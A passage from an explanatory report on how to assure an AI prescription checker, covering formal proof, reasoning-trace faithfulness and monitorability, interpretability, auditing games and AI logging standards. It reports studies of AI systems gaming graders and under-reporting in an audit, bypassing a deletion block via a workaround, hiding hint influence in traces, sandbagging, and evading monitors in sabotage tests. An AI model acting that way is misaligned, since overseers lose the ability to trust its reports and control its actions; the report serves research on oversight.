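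A formal statement can also be true only because no case meets its conditions. If the engineer mistakenly limits the rule to patients who are both over 18 and under 12, every program satisfies it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which an early draft of a Lean statement left out a relation between two sets of coordinates. The omission would have left one of the theorem's assumptions without content. A model translated the Lean statement back into literal English, and a separate judge compared the translation with the original and flagged the difference.

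### How often translations go wrong

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that a model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Models have improved greatly since, but wrong translations still have to be filtered out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2025 benchmark for which automated checks of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then removed further errors.

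People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that mathematicians translated by hand and then reviewed. AI models audited the translations and found genuine mistakes in 11 (22%). They also found seven papers that had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the published theorem was false. The team corrected its translations before releasing the dataset. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 such corrections by October 2026.

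An automatic reviewer would help if it were accurate enough. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 formal statements, 110 of which did not match their informal source. The share of mismatches is high because the researchers searched project histories for suspected errors, so it does not estimate the error rate in formal mathematics. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the statements correctly. Its two reported scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 good translations. The labels are not entirely independent, since GPT-6 Astra proposed them and a person reviewed only the cases where the model was uncertain.

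Qiu and colleagues also found that one manuscript in OpenAI's October collection requires a two-dimensional geometric object, but its Lean version omits that requirement. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission, so a careful reader can take it into account.

Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof. For the main theorem of one project on Brownian motion, a tool found 227 connected definitions and results and picked out 14 whose meaning a person should check. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is even easier to check because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for over a century, whereas the hospital has no comparably settled definition of a dangerous order.

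Formalising an argument can also expose errors that ordinary review misses. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an attempt to translate a paper into Lean using GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempt revealed gaps in two cases of the argument. Several AI reviews had missed these gaps, and the model repaired them.

### Proof outside mathematics

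Vendors and researchers use "proof" for at least three kinds of guarantee about AI systems.

| A proof about | What it covers | What the hospital still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Whether that answer agrees with a set of formal rules | The rules, and the translation of the answer into logic |
| A network | Every input in a stated range | Whether the range and the property are the ones that matter |
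| A system in its surroundings | Everything that a mathematical model of those surroundings allows | Whether the real hospital behaves like the model |

(Cryptography can also prove which model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right.)

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells software that uses formal proof to check individual AI answers. Its *Prove It, Part 1* describes a lender's chatbot that tells a customer an 8% deposit is enough when the lender requires 20%. The lender first writes down its policy, which the software translates into logic as "if a customer qualifies, the deposit is at least 20%". It translates the chatbot's reply as "this customer qualifies with a deposit of 8%". A program called a solver then looks for a situation in which both statements are true. There is none, so the software flags the reply.

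AWS contrasts this with statistical assurance and writes that "there is no confidence interval". That is a fair description of the solver's step but not of the whole product, which also has to translate everyday language correctly. If the prescription company's chatbot tells a nurse "you can give another gram now", the translator has to work out which drug and patient the chatbot means, and when the last dose was. When AWS made the product generally available in 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is a vendor's best-case figure, and even a 1% error rate would be 100 times the prescription company's limit of one dangerous miss in 10,000.

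AWS also sells a check on agents' actions that avoids much of the translation problem. A gateway compares each of an agent's tool requests with a formal policy before the tool runs. A request to change a dose already has fields for the patient, the drug and the amount, so a rule such as "no dose change without a doctor's approval" can apply to it directly. AWS says that a manipulated or mistaken agent cannot bypass the policy. Even if that is true, the agent can still make a harmful request that the policy allows, and the gateway doesn't protect software that the agent can reach by another route.

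### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is itself a mathematical function $f$, so researchers can try to prove that its output has some property $P$ for every input in a set $X$:

$$\forall x\in X:\ P(f(x))$$

The most common property is robustness, for example that no tiny change to any pixel of a certain photo will change the label. One simple method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\,2x-y)$, with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method uses this range to calculate ranges for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the final output.

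These ranges quickly become too wide because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal $x$, their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Verifiers get more precise answers by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit's output is zero or positive. With 300 undecided units, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Good tools rule out large groups of cases at once, but the problem remains very hard in the worst case.

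*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 such units. The tool proved that some properties held for every input in the stated range, and for others it found an input that violated them. Later tools handle much larger networks. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, although some of those tests changed only a few pixels. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, more than 1,000 times as many.

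Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would have no formula to check for the company's main claim, because nobody can write down the set of all dangerous prescriptions as a range of numbers. A verifier could check narrower properties of a small network. If the company used such a network to score risk from the dose, weight and kidney function, a verifier might prove that raising the dose never lowers the score. This proof would give assurance that random testing cannot, because random tests could easily miss a violation.

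### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proof to an AI system together with its surroundings. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes

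The guarantee can be a probability. For the prescription checker, the guarantee might be that an order it passes has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a toxic drug level, given a model of how nurses administer drugs and how the body clears them.

Dalrymple also led the design of Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 with £59 million. Its central idea is that a powerful AI that nobody has to trust proposes an action or a control program, and a "gatekeeper" lets it through only with a valid proof of safety. Lean divides the work in the same way, but Safeguarded AI adds a world model. The US defence research agency DARPA instead funds systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, which is easier to analyse, through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. It planned to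 demonstrate these systems on reconnaissance by uncrewed aircraft.

The main objection, which Andrew Dickson (2024) makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs are about symbols, and no available model of biology or society is accurate and complete enough to turn them into strong guarantees about the world. A model of the hospital would have to include patients who take herbal remedies without telling anyone and nurses who give a dose twice during a busy shift. A capable AI could make this problem worse, because if it searches for plans that are safe according to the model, it may find plans that are safe only in the model.

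Supporters reply that a world model can account for uncertainty. Suppose a drug is toxic above 10 mg per litre of blood, and the kidneys clear it from between 2 and 6 litres an hour, depending on the patient. With a steady infusion, the drug level settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance. A rate of 20 mg an hour is therefore safe for everyone in that range, even if a patient's exact clearance is unknown. But a patient who clears 6 litres an hour would reach only 3.3 mg per litre, which may be too little to treat the illness. If engineers widen every uncertain range in this way, the verifier may approve almost nothing useful.

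Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback when events depart from the model. This works if the departure is detected before harm occurs, as when a blood test finds an unexpectedly high level early, but not if a reaction kills within minutes. Another reply is to start with narrower settings, such as a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have good models. Outside experts can also dispute an explicit model's assumptions one by one, and observations can refute it.

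These replies make the proposal credible for small, well-understood parts of a system but do not answer the objection for a hospital as a whole. The prescription company could realistically prove that its program never approves recorded orders that total more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. It would have to send pharmacists to the wards to find out how often the records omit something.

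## Written reasoning and internal activity as evidence

Formal proof can cover small parts of the prescription company's system, but a language model still decides whether most orders are safe. An auditor can read the model's reasoning trace or examine its internal activity to find out why it approved a particular order.

Written reasoning and internal activity could each reveal something that a test score cannot. Suppose the checker approves 1,000 orders from the kidney ward, all of them safe. It would get the same score whether it compared each dose with the patient's kidney results or learned that this ward's doctors rarely make mistakes and approved whatever they wrote. The first method will probably work for similar patients elsewhere, but the second will fail when a careless doctor joins the ward.

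### Why a trace might contain the real reasons

Models learn to write partly from human explanations, so a trace can contain a fluent medical justification that had no effect on the verdict.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations, gives the best argument that traces contain real reasons. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which sends information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. If a model has 100 layers and each layer can do at most one step, a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last needs at least ten passes through the stack. The model has to carry its progress from one pass to the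 next in the trace.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, where the model writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The propensity helps auditors but could disappear with a change in training. Necessity is less likely to disappear, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. The part an auditor cares about may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states this objection in its title.

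Much of the prescription checker's work is probably too easy for the argument to apply. Comparing one dose with one kidney result takes few steps. Even checking a new drug against twelve others doesn't require a long chain of steps, because the model can make the comparisons in parallel.

### Planting a hint

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its trace, so researchers give the model a known reason to change its answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

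Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this design well known. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so, but their traces mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

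Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. On average, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

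This result is hard to compare with Anthropic's, though it looks much better. Both experiments tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how it is defined. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got average rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest rate comes from using one AI judge to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The highest comes from a keyword search, with three other AI judges used to classify the cases in which the search found nothing.

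| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledge an expert's influence in only about half the cases by the first method, but more often than any other hint by the second. The keyword search counts a trace as an acknowledgement even if it mentions the professor and then argues for option C on other grounds. Young compared the graders with each other but not with human labels, so neither has a measured error rate. A hospital that asked for "90% faithful traces" would also have to specify the grader.

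Young also compared the traces with the final answers, which matters when users see only the answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed did. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash had the widest gap, at 97.8% and 3%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was close behind, at 93% and 0%. If the checker's explanation to the pharmacist is like these answers, it will leave out influences that the trace mentions.

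Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a pharmacist could ask a model whether drug A is safer than drug B for a patient, and separately whether B is safer than A. If the model says yes both times and argues persuasively for each answer, at least one argument is wrong, and something other than the facts about the drugs may have produced an answer. The reasoning models the paper tested were more faithful than the others, but not entirely faithful.

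### Editing the trace

If the trace determines the answer, changing it should change the answer. Researchers have cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments in which models often reached the correct answer anyway.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests written reasoning one sentence at a time. It removes a sentence to see whether the answer changes, presents each sentence alone to see whether it is enough to produce the answer, and shuffles the order. The paper tested 16 leading models on judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Some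 models trained to reason depended more on their written steps. But switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4 made its written reasoning less faithful on the film reviews.

These tasks are easy, so the low figures are roughly what Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts. A model that can judge a film review in one pass doesn't need its trace. Redundancy can also make a faithful trace look as if it had no effect on the answer. If the checker writes "kidney function is poor" twice, removing either sentence alone doesn't change the verdict, even if the verdict depends on that fact.

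*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank the deeper objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. The tests can still refute a particular explanation. If the checker's trace gives poor kidney function as the only reason for a warning, and a tester changes that line to "normal" but the verdict stays the same, the trace probably left out something that mattered.

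### Monitorability

An auditor may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. To check whether an agent is about to change a dose without approval, the auditor can use a trace that includes the plan but omits nearly everything else. Researchers call a trace's usefulness for such checks monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* quotes a definition by Guan and colleagues, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the trace.

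A trace can be faithful or monitorable without being both. It can be unfaithful in many details and still reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for. It can also contain only true statements about the model's reasoning but omit the one fact the auditor needs.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into two parts that an AI grader can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The Google DeepMind researchers found high scores for several leading models on difficult benchmarks. However, a high coverage score shows only that the written reasons would be enough to produce the answer, and the model may have used other reasons. Emmons and colleagues recommend their method as a complement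 to tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

A direct test of a monitor requires cases where the right answer is known, and those cases must be counted carefully. Suppose a model passes a coding task 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 passes, or 75%, so a monitor that attributes every pass to the hint is probably wrong about some of them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of passes that the monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum. A monitor that attributes 60% of passes to the hint scores 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. The score is capped at 1, so a monitor that attributes every pass to the hint gets the maximum score, and false alarms need a separate count.

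OpenAI's main measure avoids this problem by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That spring, by contrast, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* had described GPT-5.5's monitorability as mostly similar to that of its predecessors.

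In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions asked whether a planted change had influenced the answer, others which steps the model had taken, and others whether its output had a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the task's scoring. The monitor saw only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI found that:

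- with the trace alone, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths
- with actions and outputs alone, it did better on Astra
- with everything, it again did worse on Astra at most lengths

Most of the drop came from shorter traces, which often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote longer traces, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two tests. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, although its traces revealed less about the opinion's influence.

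Astra can also do a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning, and UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of these tasks, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

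The causes are still uncertain, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them in training. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its trace looks can make the trace a worse record of how the model reaches decisions.

Astra's architecture has attracted more public concern. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word. In the earlier example, ten loops through 100 layers would allow 1,000 dependent steps with nothing written down. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain why Astra has more control over its traces than earlier models. The experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further.

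A new architecture does not always make monitoring harder. Google's DiffusionGemma refines many words at once instead of writing them in order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though its traces were shorter. The evidence is incomplete, because in one group of tests DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, leaving the monitor nothing to detect.

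OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because the model had respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor in alignment tests. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because monitoring is supposed to catch the misbehaviour that tests miss. Good test results are therefore a weak reason to accept less monitoring, particularly when the model often recognises tests. The company does monitor Astra's actions as well as its traces, and it concluded that the field needs auditing methods that don't rely on traces alone.

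OpenAI also promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not say what the limit is. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI was keeping this promise if it specified a number, a test and a monitor. According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard could specify all three.

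### Finding a cause inside the network

A network's internal activity can contain information that the trace leaves out. Researchers who study it, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, usually look for a pattern and then test whether the model uses it. The company's claim that insurance status has no influence on the verdict shows how this works:

1. Run the model on pairs of orders that differ only in the insurance field, and record its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each word.
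2. Look for a pattern that separates the two groups. The simplest is the average difference between their activations. Another method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers call such patterns features and name them after the inputs that activate them most strongly.
3. Remove the pattern and let the model finish. If $h$ is the list of activations and $d$ is the pattern, scaled to length 1, the edited list is $h-(h\cdot d)\,d$.
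4. Check whether the verdict changes, and compare the effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

Step 3 is essential because a network can represent information without using it. The insurance field is in the patient's record, so the model will probably represent it somewhere, but that alone does not refute the company's claim.

To trace a causal path, researchers copy the activity of one component at a time from one run into another. Suppose the checker warns with probability 0.9 when a patient's kidney function is low and 0.1 when it is normal. If copying one component's activity from the first run into the second raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, that component carries half of the effect:

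$$\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.5$$

By repeating this, researchers can map a chain of components, called a circuit, from the kidney result to the verdict. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may also carry it by another route. An edit can also push the network into a state that never occurs in real use, in which case a changed verdict is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

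### Reading activity in plain language

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an AI investigator compared such descriptions of the model's activations with the visible text of transcripts that other monitors had flagged.

In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its trace that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap. In another case, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. Just before the model used a workaround, the descriptions suggested that it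 was acting as if the user had approved the deletion, although the user had not.

If the descriptions are right, they explain behaviour that the trace does not. But they come from a model that can be wrong, and Anthropic gives no error rates for them. The investigator looked mainly at suspicious transcripts, so the examples cannot show how often such mismatches occur. The activations came from an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released.

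The investigator was also a Claude model, and Claude sorted the investigator's findings into themes before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic document, warns that evaluators drawn largely from the model's own family may agree because they share assumptions. It concludes that some of the document's verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

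### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games test whether such methods reveal hidden flaws. One group trains a model to have a flaw, and other groups look for it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known auditing game. Reward models are programs that score answers during training. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models tend to favour, including what they favour by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

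This is encouraging, since examining the model's internals helped to uncover a flaw that was not obvious in ordinary use. But four attempts on one model give a very rough detection rate. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 25%. The success was also not due to interpretability alone, since access to the training data helped. And because no team examined a model without a hidden objective, the game could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective where none existed.

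In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, only some of which would sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test) under certain conditions. Another team studied the models' behaviour, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones sandbagged. An auditor who relied on the first game alone would have been overconfident in these methods.

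### What would make either method count as assurance

A company that wants to use reasoning traces or internal activity as evidence first needs to know how often its method misses a real case and how often it raises a false alarm. Both rates have to be measured on test cases where the answer is known because someone planted it. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor catches more than 95% of such cases takes 59 planted cases with no misses.

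Published figures can make a monitor look more effective than it is. In one test, Anthropic instructed Opus 5 to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. The monitor's miss rate, meaning the share of completed side tasks it failed to catch, could be higher because the model may often have failed at the side task. If the model completed the side task in only 20% of attempts, the monitor missed 20–25% of those.

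A classifier's measured detection rate also depends on which cases it is tested on. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data on GPT-5.5, a misbehaviour classifier caught 20 of 21 clearly serious incidents, but only 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline ones.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of the checker's dangerous misses and wrongly flag 1% of other orders. In a hospital with 500,000 orders and 50 dangerous misses a year, it would flag about 47 of the misses and 5,000 harmless orders. Only about one flag in 106 would be real, but at two minutes each, a pharmacist could review them all in under 170 hours, much less time than checking every order would take. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that monitors with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily make a second attempt.

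The company also needs to say in advance what result would show the method to be wrong. For written reasoning, it could predict that changing a kidney result described as decisive in the trace will change the verdict in at least 95% of cases. A test could show that prediction to be false, whereas the claim that the trace shows the model's reasoning rules out little. For internal activity, the company could predict which edits will change the verdict and have an independent tester try them on new orders. Without a prediction, a researcher who examines thousands of features is likely to find one that seems to fit.

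Finally, the rates have to hold for the model in use. When UK AISI gave Anthropic's models a task in which an AI had already begun to compromise safety research, it found discrepancies between reasoning and output at a rate of 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5. An auditor who had learned how far to trust one model's traces would have misjudged the other's. Retraining can also change what a pattern of activations represents. After an update, the company would have to repeat the planted cases before relying on its monitor again.

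### Checking claims instead of explanations

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, propose that AI systems return evidence that outsiders, such as hospitals, can check without trusting the model or its account of itself.

Their simplest example is the claim that $N = 474{,}397{,}531$ is prime. To support it, the model supplies the factorisation $N-1 = 2\times3\times5\times251^3$ and a number $a = 46{,}305{,}020$. Anyone can then check that $a^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$, and that $a^{(N-1)/p}$ does not for $p$ equal to 2, 3, 5 or 251. A theorem guarantees that only a prime passes these checks, so the proof holds however the model found $a$, even if its trace describes a search for divisors that never took place.

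Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. Bowers and Ludäscher had a model turn 164 pages of briefs in a US Supreme Court case into 40 arguments, with 52 links showing where one argument attacks another and 40 showing where one supports another. A short program confirmed that every link led to a real entry in the file, but a lawyer still has to check whether the model understood the briefs.

The prescription checker could do something similar for its warnings. A warning that cites Monday's kidney result and the maximum dose in the hospital's drug guide gives the pharmacist two facts to check. A pass is harder to support because it claims that no danger exists. The checker would have to list every interaction and limit it had considered, and someone would have to notice what was missing.

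Konrad and colleagues apply the same idea to whole deployments. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an understanding of a model's internals as the deciding condition for using it. They argue that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work because examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence provide enough control. They also cite a clinical study in which a model's internal activity registered hazards 53 percentage points better than its output did, so locating the information inside the model had not made the model act on it.

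That gap also supports a more favourable view of internal activity as evidence. If a model's internal activity reliably indicates dangerous orders that its verdicts miss, the prescription company could build an alarm that monitors this activity and test the alarm on labelled orders like any other detector, without having to explain why it works.

The case for verification is strong for claims about answers. The company can show that its checker misses at most one dangerous order in 10,000 without knowing how the checker works. It can even test the insurance claim directly, by changing the insurance field in thousands of records and counting how many verdicts change. Examining the model's internal activity would add evidence if the model inferred insurance status from details the tester had not thought to vary, such as an address.

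The surgeon comparison is weaker for claims about how a model will behave given an opportunity that no test reproduced. Examiners know a good deal about how people behave when nobody is watching, and a dishonest surgeon cannot work in a thousand hospitals at once, as a model can. OpenAI points out that a monitor that sees only actions often cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake. An auditor asked to rule out deliberate underperformance therefore needs some evidence about the model's reasoning. Konrad and colleagues accept internal evidence as one input among several and acknowledge that it can reveal objectives. So far, auditors have found a planted objective in one model but could not reliably identify the sandbagging models among five, which is too little evidence to support a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

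## Logs and the reconstruction of decisions

Suppose a hospital patient suffers a serious bleed after the prescription checker passed an order for her blood thinner. An investigator has to find out how the checker handled that order. Test scores and studies of the model's internals describe how the checker usually behaves, so the investigator also needs a record the system made at the time.

### The record of one prescription

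The patient weighs 70 kilograms, and her doctor ordered 70 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours. A good record of the checker's decision might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Order received 9 March 2027, 14:02:11; verdict 14:02:14 |
| Model and software | Model 4.2, retrieval software 1.9 |
| Instructions and settings | Prompt version 31, with the settings that control randomness |
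| Input | Enoxaparin 70 mg every 12 hours; weight 70 kg |
| Retrieved document | Hospital drug guide, February edition, page on enoxaparin |
| Tool call | Asked the laboratory system for the latest kidney result |
| Tool result | 55 ml per minute, dated 16 February |
| Output | Pass, no warning |
| People responsible | Prescribing doctor; pharmacist on duty |
| Override | None |

The laboratory's files contain a newer result of 24 ml per minute, released on 8 March. Below 30, the usual dose is 70 mg once a day, so the patient received twice as much as she should have. The checker's verdict was reasonable for the kidney result it received, and the fault was in its connection to the laboratory. If the log had contained only the order and the verdict, the investigator might have blamed the model, and the company might have retrained it without repairing the connection.

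The version numbers show whether the hospital was running the system the company had tested. The prompt version matters because new instructions can change verdicts even if the model stays the same. The record should also include the reasoning trace, although the trace may leave out what determined the verdict.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, distinguish five kinds of logging fault: missing events, missing fields, logs kept for less than six months, manual or sampled recording, and no link to the system's version. They treat six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. This is their interpretation of the AI Act, since Article 12 doesn't list these fields. Their list omits tool results, which explain the error in this case.

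Driouich and colleagues built software to find compliance faults in companies' answers to questionnaires. In a small test on nine AI systems, it identified every case of logs being kept for too short a time, because it only had to compare the stated period with the six-month minimum. It was less accurate across all types of fault, many of which don't involve a number to compare.

### The two draft logging standards

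According to the iTeh Standards sample of prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard for the AI Act, logs should let an authority or the provider verify that a system was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. The investigator needs more than this, because the checker met both conditions when it passed the enoxaparin order.

Two other parts of the draft would help more. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a warning that the checker should have given. The checker cannot detect its own misses, so in practice it would have to log every pass. The draft also requires that, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

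The provider chooses the level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and risks. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrotechnical association VDE, adds that the draft covers the events deployers need for monitoring and what the instructions for use must contain.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 deals with the logging system itself. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the standard, lists what can trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. Providers must justify how they decide which events to log, and must specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. They must also make connections between entries traceable, but only where this is necessary to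 manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says the work was divided deliberately. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents it relies on for its requirements, so a company following the European standard will probably need both.

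Neither standard was final at its last recorded stage. The European draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If it appears on schedule, the Commission will have about six months to assess and cite it before the first high-risk duties begin. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026, according to Smith, and an undated catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also labels it a final draft. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed both as under development in July.

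### When a complete log cannot answer the question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can record every action and still not contain the fact a regulator must decide. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can derive the right answer from its contents. No such procedure exists if two histories would leave the same record but require different answers.

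The enoxaparin record fails this test on an important question, because it doesn't show whether the pharmacist could have stopped the order. The log would contain the same entry, "Override: none", in either of two cases. The order may have appeared on her screen at 14:03, 22 minutes before the drug left the pharmacy at 14:25. Or a nurse may have taken the drug from an automatic cabinet at 14:03, before the pharmacist could see the order.

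Janssen holds that to support such a finding, a record must assign events to legal categories (typing) and show the relation between events on which the answer depends. Suppose an agent changes a dose and the log shows that user 417 clicked "OK" fifteen seconds earlier. To establish that a doctor approved the change, the record must show that user 417 was a doctor with authority to prescribe (typing) and that the click referred to this change and not to another order (relation).

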